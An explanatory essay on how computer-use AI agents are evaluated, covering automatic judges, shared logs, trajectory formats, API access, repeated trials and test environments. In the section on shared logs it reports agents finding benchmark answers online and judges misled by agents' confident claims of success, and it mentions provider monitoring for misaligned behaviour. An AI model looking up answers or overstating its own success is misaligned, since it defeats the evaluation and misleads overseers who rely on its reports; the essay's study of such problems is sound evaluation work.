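WebJudge, using OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, agreed with the human verdict on 85.7% of runs, averaged over six agents. For Operator, it agreed on 83.7% of 300 runs, leaving about 49 in dispute. Yet it put Operator's success rate at 58.3%, close to the human figure of 61.3%, because its mistakes largely cancelled out. These figures imply that it rejected about 29 runs that people had accepted and accepted about 20 that people had rejected. A judge like this is good enough to estimate a success rate, but much less reliable for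 deciding whether a particular run succeeded.

Two older judges did worse than WebJudge. Their agreement with people fell as Operator's runs got longer, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high even at 80 actions. Autonomous Evaluation receives only the final screenshot, so it can miss a filter that the agent set 50 steps earlier. WebVoyager's judge receives all the screenshots, and Operator's long runs produced more of them than the model could handle well.

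The 85.7% may be a little high, because one example of failure in WebJudge's instructions is a filter set to 2001–2012 when the task asked for 2004–2012, the same error as in the Mercedes run. Xue and colleagues also tried WebJudge with more general instructions on the trajectories from AgentRewardBench. Experts agreed with 82.0% of the successes it reported there, but it found fewer than half of the successes they identified.

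### Automatic judges since WebJudge

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, a judge from Microsoft Research. It writes a list of criteria before it sees the run, so that the agent's behaviour cannot influence them, and then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It also looks for side effects the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. It gives one score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that does everything right until a login page blocks it can get a full score for its work and still fail the task.

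Rosset and colleagues compared the two judges on 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, with labels from outside annotators:

| | WebJudge with o4-mini | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 64% | 88% |
| Failed runs accepted as successes | 40% | 8% |
| Successful runs rejected | 12% | 31% |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

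> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.53 to 0.57, so the verifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves. After reading its reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always because it had pointed out a failure they had missed. (They may also have deferred to it in some cases.)

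WebJudge's agreement was 64% here and 85.7% in the original study. Both studies used Online-Mind2Web tasks, but the agents and annotators differed, so an agreement rate from one study is a poor guide to how a judge will do in another.

Rosset and colleagues also used their verifier to rescore existing trajectories. The success rate of a GPT-5 agent fell from 90.6% to 71.0% on WebVoyager and from 62.0% to 48.6% on Online-Mind2Web. It would be a mistake to treat the lower figures as the truth, since the verifier rejects many real successes. If its error rates on Fara-7B also held for GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web, the true success rate would be:

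> (48.6% − 8%) ÷ (100% − 31% − 8%) = 67%

That is higher than the original score. The error rates may well differ for a stronger agent, so 67% is not a good estimate either. It does show that a strict judge can be as misleading as a lenient one.

Other recent results vary widely. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people 97.0% of the time (kappa 0.94) on tasks from the project's own set of 16 applications. People also checked 480 accepted runs and found no outright failures. In *SCALECUA* (2026), automatic checking programs agreed with expert reviewers on 82.5% of 160 runs.

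Sun and colleagues used the OSReward trajectories to find out what AI judges rely on. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed accuracy by less than half a point. The judges relied mostly on the agent's own account of the run, which is why a confident claim of success could mislead them. Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. This gives some support to a rule on OSU NLP's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, which requires submissions to list factual actions and leave out anything the agent claimed.

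### What shared logs have revealed

Anyone can rescore public trajectories without running an agent. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for 150 trajectories that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task but the checker had rejected it, and in seven the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

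If 10.7% of an agent's recorded failures are really successes, a published score of 40% should be about 46%. But Dong and colleagues checked only failures, and some of the recorded successes may be wrong too. The 15.3% figure is also a rough estimate, because when two AI models and two groups of people each reviewed the same 104 runs, the share of verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

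Without the screenshots, each AI judge changed its verdict on 12 or 13 of the 150 runs. Some of that is probably noise, since Sun and colleagues found that running a judge twice on the same record can change 6–9% of its verdicts. But both judges recognised fewer of the wrongly failed runs, one 8 instead of 14 and the other 6 instead of 10.

Stored trajectories also let others look for loops. The most common cause of real failures was an agent repeating an action that had no effect, such as clicking "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page showed no results. Dong and colleagues suggest searching for these loops with a simple rule that flags exact repeats, though they have not tested one.

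The largest collection of logs here comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Kapoor and colleagues recorded every call to a model across 21,730 runs, or about 2.5 billion tokens. Nobody could read all of that. They used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches logs for a described behaviour, and then checked a sample of its findings by hand. The logs revealed several problems that the scores had hidden:

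- In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent found the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper.
- Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. The benchmark gives this the same score as doing nothing, though a customer would not.
- An agent supplied with TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, had real test tasks among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this after they had paid for the runs, and had to discard the results.
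- On three benchmarks, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure.

A detailed log can lead to counting errors. Tracing software often stores a run as a tree of "spans", each of which records one operation and can contain smaller spans. *A²E* (2026), a tool for auditing agents, records runs this way. If a span and a smaller one inside it both record the same model response, adding up all the spans counts that response twice.

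According to an October 5, 2026 notice on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page, the reported costs and token counts for some models are exactly twice what they should be. Models with a single span are unaffected. The notice does not identify which rows are wrong, and the team has not yet published corrected figures.

Cost comparisons are therefore unreliable for now. The page lists $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use and $171 for GPT-5 in SeeAct, another web agent, a ratio of about 9. If the error affects only one of these costs, the true ratio is either 4.6 or 18. The accuracy scores do not depend on the cost calculation, and the team can correct the costs from the stored logs without new runs.

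### Formats for sharing trajectories

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that raw agent logs follow no common standard, so a program that reads one agent's logs may not be able to read another's. The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) is one attempt to fix this, described in Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* as a standard way to log the complete history of a run. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) presents a much smaller format that keeps only what its judging system, LiteTrajEval, needs.

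The ATIF column below combines the fields of a single step with those of the whole file. The step fields come from NVIDIA's *Struct AtifStep*, and the file fields come from an implementation by the programming language project Go (2026) and an independent Python package, PyPI's *atif*.

| Information | ATIF | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A message from the user | Its own field |
| Order of steps | Step number | Step number |
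| Who acted | System, user or agent | No field |
| Action | Tool calls | Type and input |
| What came back | Observation | Output |
| Agent's reasoning | Optional field | No field |
| Time of each step | Optional field | No field |
| Agent and model | Agent's name and version, and the model's name | No field |
| Tokens and cost | Metrics for each step and for the whole run | No field |
| Errors | No field of their own | Status: ok, warning or error |
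| Final answer | The agent's last message | Its own field |

ATIF is the better choice for an evaluator who wants others to check a time limit, because LiteTrajEval's format has nowhere to record the time. But the time is optional in ATIF, so a file can follow the format and still be useless for checking the limit. LiteTrajEval's status field is convenient, but a set of rules fills it in, and "ok" means only that no rule found a problem.

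In NVIDIA's version of ATIF, a screenshot can be a separate file or a link to a remote address. Links can stop working, so an evaluator should store the image files with the log.

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) reports that some agents, including Claude Code and Codex, already produce ATIF. For an agent that produced only plain text, the researchers wrote a converter that reconstructs the steps as well as it can. Someone testing a product by hand can similarly reconstruct the steps by entering the actions and times from a video and adding a step marked "user" wherever they solved a CAPTCHA, but they cannot recover reasoning that the product never displayed. They should label the file as a reconstruction and record the test date, permission settings, time limit and loop rule in the notes field.

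### Reasons not to publish everything

Storage is the easiest problem to solve. If Operator produced 100 screenshots for each of the 300 tasks on Online-Mind2Web, at half a megabyte each, the full set would take 15 gigabytes. Processing the images is harder, because WebJudge makes a separate model call for each one, which would mean 30,000 calls. Xue and colleagues trained a small model to select the screenshots instead, which cut the paid calls to two per run.

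Privacy is a harder problem because a screen recording captures everything on the screen, including the tester's name, saved addresses and any message that pops up. A test account with invented details avoids most of this, but some tasks need a real account or show other people's information. OSU NLP publishes the human verdict for each task, so researchers who can't test every task because of privacy, cost or legal limits can still compare agents on the tasks they were able to run.

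Publishing trajectories can also leak answers. A successful BearCubs trajectory contains the answer and the path to it, so publishing one reveals an answer that was meant to stay private. Replacing old questions only limits the damage. The eight AssistantBench runs show that agents do find published answers. Logs can also end up in training data, which Dong and colleagues list as a separate form of contamination.

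The Holistic Agent Leaderboard encrypts its logs and publishes instructions for decrypting them. This keeps the answers out of search results and makes them less likely to end up in training data by accident, but an agent that can run code could still follow the instructions and decrypt the logs.

Evaluators can also release part of the record. *AgentSim* (2026), a platform for simulating agents, publishes its data as full traces, which include the reasoning and everything the model read and wrote, and as shorter lists of actions with their inputs and outputs. Releasing only the action lists would not protect BearCubs, because an action's output may contain the answer. For a benchmark like BearCubs, evaluators could instead publish each run's verdict and length immediately, share the full trajectories with researchers on request, and make them public after replacing the questions.

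## What API access changes

Other people can check a run from its stored trajectory, but they need the agent to repeat it. At least two of the four computer-use agents in BearCubs no longer exist. API access makes a test much easier to repeat, although providers also change and retire the models behind their APIs. An evaluator who uses an API is also testing a different system from the one customers use.

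### What became of the BearCubs agents

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, as a website for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. *Introducing Operator* (2025) promised developers API access to the underlying model "soon". Song and colleagues finished testing Operator by hand on March 1. Ten days later, OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* announced computer use as a built-in tool for developers.

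Waiting for the API would not have given the evaluators Operator itself, though, because developers had to run the browser or desktop themselves, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) suspected on the day of the release. Anthropic already offered Claude's computer use on the same terms.

Operator became part of ChatGPT Agent on July 17, 2025, and Song and colleagues began testing the new product the next day. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, ChatGPT Agent fell from four million weekly users to under one million within months. OpenAI has since closed both products and sends users to ChatGPT Work. It also discontinued the Atlas browser, which *Beyond Chat and Clicks* had tested. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave August 9, 2026, as the browser's last day.

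Proxy is harder to trace. Akkil and colleagues cite its launch announcement from an internet archive instead of from Convergence's own website.

The API version of Operator's model remained available for about a year after Operator shut down. An email to developers, *Deprecation notice*, set July 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for computer-use-preview-2025-03-11. For 16 months, researchers could have rerun BearCubs on a system closely related to Operator, but they can no longer do so through the standard API.

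### What a program can start in 2026

Developers can now use most of the strongest models to operate computers. Aggarwal and colleagues tested Claude, Gemini, GPT, Muse and Kimi models, each through the provider's computer-use API or a public reference agent.

OpenAI also offers the harness and the browser. Its Agents API, which runs agents in the Codex harness, entered public beta on September 10, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. On September 29 it added computer use in a browser that OpenAI hosts. This is probably the closest a program can get to ChatGPT Work, which PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* describes as also built around Codex.

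In the Agents API, the developer's own application handles sign-ins and requests to visit a website, so an evaluator can apply the same rule to them in every run. A setting that is off by default regularly gives the model the time. Evaluators who want to apply shorter time limits to old records should leave it off, because an agent that receives the time may pace itself.

The finished consumer products still need a person to operate them. Between June and early November 2026, OpenAI did not announce a way for a program to start ChatGPT Work itself. Claude in Chrome is a browser extension, and Google's auto browse works inside Chrome. A company account did not help much with ChatGPT Agent, because the logs OpenAI provided to large customers included the conversations but not the agent's individual actions.

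One improvement in products is that a tester can sometimes see and choose the model. Users of ChatGPT Work can select GPT-6.1 Terra from a list. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* describe a gradual rollout, so two testers on the same day may not both have it.

### How cua-speedrun times a run

The system that Aggarwal and colleagues built, cua-speedrun, shows what an evaluator gains from API access. A program does everything that the person at the web page did in BearCubs:

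1. It starts a fresh copy of the desktop and prepares the agent. None of this counts towards the run length, and neither does time spent waiting for a free machine.
2. It gives the agent the instruction and starts the clock.
3. Whenever the agent requests an action, the program carries it out, returns a screenshot and records how long this took.
4. It stops the clock when the agent finishes or reaches a limit. On OSWorld the time limit was 11 hours per task, with a separate limit on actions or model responses.
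5. It scores the result and saves the actions and screenshots.

The records from step 3 make it possible to divide the run length:

> agent time = run length − environment time

Environment time is how long the desktop takes to carry out actions and return screenshots, including any pauses the agent asks for. Agent time is everything else, mainly waiting for the model. GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 89.5 seconds per OSWorld task, of which 75.7 were agent time and 13.8 environment time. Someone with a stopwatch can measure only the total, so they can't tell a slow website from a slow agent.

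This division does not fully isolate the agent. In the fast version of the harness, the desktop's own processing fell from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the average run lengthened to 99.0 seconds. Because screenshots often came too early, the agent took more steps and requested more pauses. Agent time rose to 93.9 seconds, although the model and its settings had not changed. Agent times are therefore comparable only between runs in the same environment.

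cua-speedrun retries a task if the infrastructure fails, but if the agent fails, the run ends and the failure counts. Akkil and colleagues had a similar rule for their manual tests, but a person had to apply it each time. In cua-speedrun, the programmer decides once what counts as an infrastructure failure. A mistake in that decision affects every run in the same way, so it is easier to find and correct than a tester's inconsistent judgement.

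### Repeated trials

Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks. It scored 90.8 ± 1.8% and took 89.5 ± 2.2 seconds per task (± standard deviation across the five runs).

Astra scored 91.6% in four trials and 87.6% in one. The difference came from two tasks that it failed only in the lower-scoring trial. Its scores on the other 48 tasks were the same in every trial. More attempts would barely have helped, because Astra fully completed 87.2% of tasks in an average trial and 88.0% in at least one of the five.

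The 250 runs lasted 6.2 hours in total. With eight running at once, as in an example in the cua-speedrun documentation, they would take less than an hour, and nobody would have to watch. The model calls cost about $133. BearCubs had no repeated trials of Operator, and running three would have required someone to watch for another 39 hours.

When OpenAI launched Operator, it published repeated trials for a handful of prompts. Operator created a Spotify playlist in 10 attempts out of 10, but found a suitable townhouse on the property site Redfin in only 3 out of 10. In a search for a concert hall, its success rose from 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10 when the prompt gave more precise opening hours and a hint to use the website's filters. BearCubs ran each question once, so a question like the Redfin search would have counted as a success or a failure depending on luck.

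Operator's BearCubs score was probably less stable than Astra's on OSWorld, where every run began from the same desktop.

Even Astra did not always solve a task the same way. It succeeded in all five trials of a task to clean up film titles in a spreadsheet, but in one trial it entered formulas row by row and took 97 seconds, while in another it filled the whole column at once and took 40. With a one-minute limit, it would have passed only the faster of these two trials.

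The ± 1.8 also leaves out the uncertainty from testing on only 50 tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues selected these from a pool of 295 so that scores on the small set would be close to scores on the full one. Using the small set reduced run time by 85%. To check the method, they repeatedly left one model out when selecting tasks, then compared its scores on the two sets. These differed by 2.2 percentage points on average. A two-point gap between agents therefore means little, however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

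### A model behind an API is not the product

The best evidence that an API score can differ from the score of a product built on the same model is Aggarwal and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex and in a plain harness that calls the API directly. The full results add the average time and cost per task:

| Reasoning effort | Direct harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.8%, 74 seconds, 1.1 cents | 75.6%, 145 seconds, 2.5 cents |
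| Medium | 75.6%, 119 seconds, 1.9 cents | 67.6%, 189 seconds, 3.5 cents |
| High | 81.6%, 161 seconds, 2.9 cents | 79.6%, 325 seconds, 7.6 cents |

At low effort the gap is about seven tasks out of 50, far more than Astra's score varied between trials. At high effort the gap is one task, which could easily be chance, because only Astra was run five times. Codex was slower and more expensive at every setting.

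Luna scored lower in the direct harness than in Codex at low effort and higher at medium effort, so no fixed correction turns an API score into a product score.

Small choices in a harness can also affect how long an agent takes. Astra normally sends several actions in one response. At its highest effort setting, requiring a new screenshot after every action left its score at 91.6% but raised its average time from 127 to 183 seconds. A 150-second limit would probably have affected the two versions very differently.

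Researchers who write their own harness can also get it wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues built a test application that records the mouse and keyboard input it receives, and compared this with what the model had asked for. They found several errors in widely used tools:

- A harness for Gemini turned a request to scroll down by five notches into a scroll up by 600.
- The same harness typed out the name of the F5 key instead of pressing it.
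- A harness for Qwen3.5 carried out only the first of several actions in a response.
- A common method of sending keyboard input typed ">" for "<" and left out accented letters.

Eleven of the 94 inputs tested with that last method failed until the method was fixed. In a benchmark score, each failure would look like a mistake by the model. Products have bugs too, but those bugs affect customers, so they should affect the product's score.

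Some of the provider's protections still apply when a model is used through an API. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour during agent work and can stop a conversation for review. An evaluator should record such a stop separately from timeouts and model mistakes.

### Versions, speeds and prices

A model name in an API is more informative than the date of a test on a web page, but it does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later it fixed a bug in how it encoded images for them, which had made both models worse at visual tasks, including computer use. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised developers to rerun any evaluations that used images. Readers would need the date of each run to tell whether a published score came from before or after the fix.

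Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. The name chat-latest refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it three times between June and October 2026. The name is useful for following a product but a poor choice for a test that others will want to repeat.

Even an exact model version is available only for a limited time. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a standard model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview such as computer-use-preview. It plans to shut down o3 on December 11, 2026, and gpt-4o-2024-11-20, one of the BearCubs baselines, on January 14, 2027. After that, outside researchers won't be able to rerun the OpenAI agents in BearCubs or this baseline unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity. OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation platform, Evals, to close on November 30, so it's risky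 to leave the only copy of a result with a provider.

Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because a researcher can keep a copy and run it on the same hardware years later. They were not the best agents in cua-speedrun, though. Kimi K3 at its highest effort scored 89.6% on OSWorld, the same as GPT-6 Astra at high effort, but took 4.4 times as long.

Providers also change how fast a model runs. OpenAI offers some models at several speeds, and it advertised the fastest for GPT-5.6 Sol as up to 14 times faster than standard. With a 15-minute limit, a run that times out at standard speed could succeed at a faster one. The evaluator should report the speed setting along with the limit.

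One way to take the provider's speed out of a comparison is to pretend that every model writes at the same rate:

> adjusted time = environment time + tokens generated ÷ 100 per second

Claude Opus 5 at low effort had a slightly shorter measured time than Astra, at 85.9 seconds against 89.5. With the adjustment, Astra is faster, because it generated fewer tokens and had probably been running on a slower service. The adjusted times are better for comparing the agents' efficiency, while the measured times better show how long a customer would have waited, at least in the week of the test.

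API prices also change. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026, so a fixed budget per task would have bought about five times as much work the next day. Long tasks can be expensive even at current prices. Aggarwal and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-5.4 on CUA-World-Long, a benchmark of long tasks, at about $4,000, which is more than the roughly $3,000 Skyvern paid for the human evaluation of one agent on Web Bench. Five trials would cost about $20,000, so a research group that had time for manual testing might still be unable to afford the repeats.

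### When the website changes

Even with the same model version, harness and settings as the original test, a researcher may get a different result on the live web because the task has changed.

While building Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference paths. When only the path is outdated, an agent can often still reach the goal by a new one, but a grader that compares the agent's path with the old one would reject the correct run.

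OSWorld has the same problem on a smaller scale, although most of its tasks run on a desktop that the evaluator controls. Three reviewers on the cua-speedrun team checked whether each of its 369 tasks needed a live public service. They kept the 295 tasks that all three agreed did not need one and dropped the other 74 (20%).

Differences in how researchers run a test can matter as much as changes to the websites. Akkil and colleagues audited 11 published results on the original WebVoyager, including those for Operator and Proxy:

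| Condition | What the 11 results disclosed |
|---|---|
| Location of the browser | 8 did not say; 2 were in India and 1 in the US |
| CAPTCHAs and rate limits | 8 did not say; 3 counted them as failures |
| Number of tasks | 4 used all 643; 3 removed between 3 and 55; 4 gave no number |

The reported success rates range from 44% to 90.5%. Much of that range must reflect real differences between the agents, which include text-only systems from 2024 and later products. The audit shows why readers cannot tell how much of the range comes from those differences.

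Location matters because websites vary by region. ESPN, for example, leaves ice hockey off its home page in some countries, and European visitors often have to deal with a cookie banner first. More than 75 of the original tasks also contained fixed dates that have since passed. One team moved them forward by eight months, and many others did not report how they handled them. A later date can make the task harder because the agent has to click through more months in a calendar.

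Some changes favoured the agents. Skyvern replaced a search for a five-star recipe with an easier one for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars. Browser Use had people recheck the runs that an automatic judge had marked as failed or unclear, but not those marked as successful, so the corrections could only raise the score.

API access doesn't fix these problems by itself, but it does let researchers who run their own browser choose its location, whereas a product's browser runs wherever the provider puts it. The Emergence version of WebVoyager calculates dates on the day of the test, so a hotel search is always for a date, say, 20 days ahead. Akkil and colleagues also suggest that when a task stops working, the benchmark's maintainers should delete it and recalculate every earlier score. This is a good rule, but it works only if earlier testers published a result for each task.

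### Live sites or resettable environments

Evaluators can instead use an environment that they can reset, such as a virtual desktop or a private copy of a shopping site. Every run starts from the same state, so a change in the score is more likely to come from the agent. Nobody has to solve CAPTCHAs, and a task can stay the same for years.

These environments are simpler than the real web, so an agent could do well in a simplified copy of an online shop and fail in the real one. Akkil and colleagues list features that simulated sites often lack, including complicated date pickers, pages that keep loading as the user scrolls, and content embedded from other sites.

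Resettable environments are better suited to comparing agents or harnesses and measuring how much scores vary. Claims about how well an agent handles the web are better tested on live sites, as in BearCubs. Using a frozen copy of its websites would make the evaluation easier to repeat, but it would no longer test what Song and colleagues set out to test.

Resettable environments also take work to set up. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) compares the requirements of several popular benchmarks. OSWorld needs more than 20 gigabytes of memory per agent. For WebArena, a set of private websites, the recommendation is to run tasks one after another, so API access does not automatically allow parallel runs. A researcher using five benchmarks often has to write five separate connectors, and may have to start again after switching evaluation platforms.

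CUBE is a proposed standard for avoiding this repeated work. A benchmark's author writes one wrapper, and any platform that supports the standard can then run the benchmark through the same commands:

1. "Spawn" starts a task, with an optional seed that fixes any random elements, such as the layout of a generated website.
2. "Reset" returns the task to its starting state and gives the agent its first view.
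3. "Step" carries out an action and returns what the agent sees next.
4. "Evaluate" returns the score and whether the task has ended.
5. "Close" cleans up.

Each benchmark also has to include a few test tasks and a scripted agent that always solves them. A researcher can run this agent first and check that it gets full marks. Because the agent doesn't use a language model, a lower score means something is wrong with the installation. A check like this could have caught some of the input errors that Aggarwal and colleagues found, if the test tasks had used the affected keys.

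The main obstacle to CUBE is adoption. When Lacoste and colleagues published the proposal in March 2026, it covered nine of the more than 300 agent benchmarks they counted, while a rival platform, AgentBeats, already covered over 250. A new standard helps only if enough people use it, and otherwise becomes one more format to support. CUBE also cannot control the model, so resetting a task with the same seed restores the starting point, but the model's version, speed and sequence of actions can still differ. Products cannot use the interface unless a program can start them.

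*Computer Agent Arena*, a platform built by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), automatically runs two anonymous agents on the same task in matching environments on cloud computers. People choose the tasks and vote for the better agent.

The votes produced a ranking very different from those on fixed benchmarks. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks are too narrow and that their answers can leak into training data. Another possible reason is that votes reflect more than task completion. Correctness mattered most to the voters, but they also preferred agents that communicated with them and corrected their own mistakes, even when those agents completed about as much of the task as others. Votes are useful for learning what people want, but they cannot replace a success rate.

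The number of votes is also fairly small, at 2,201. The 12 agents form 66 pairs, so an even spread would give each pair about 33 votes. That is enough to distinguish a strong agent from a weak one, but not to distinguish two of similar quality.

### Why test products by hand at all

The best reason to test the product rather than the API is that customers use the model through the product, along with its harness, blocked websites, permission prompts and sign-in screens. The results for Luna show that the harness alone can move a score by 14 points, and an API test does not measure how much the other parts matter. Only a test of ChatGPT Work can show directly whether someone should trust it with a task.

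Manual tests also let outsiders examine a product without the company's help. Akkil and colleagues showed how much Operator's success varied between websites, whereas OpenAI had published only an overall figure for WebVoyager. If researchers had waited for an API, Operator would have shut down before anyone tested it.

Testing by hand makes little sense when the question is about the model. Comparing two models, measuring the effect of a time limit, and estimating how often an agent repeats a success all require many runs under equal conditions, and a program is better than a person at providing them.

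When the same model is available through both an API and a product, an evaluator can run the full benchmark several times through the API, then have a person try a random sample of perhaps 30 tasks in the product. At seven minutes per task, as for Operator on BearCubs, the person would spend about three and a half hours watching. If the agent passes a task in every API trial but fails it in the product, the trajectory may show why, for example a permission prompt or a blocked site.

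A sample of 30 tasks can show that the product and the API differ, but not that they are the same, because even if they agreed on all 30, they could still disagree on up to about 10% of the full benchmark (at 95% confidence). The evaluator should report the sample as a check on the API score, with its own date and settings, and should not combine the two scores.
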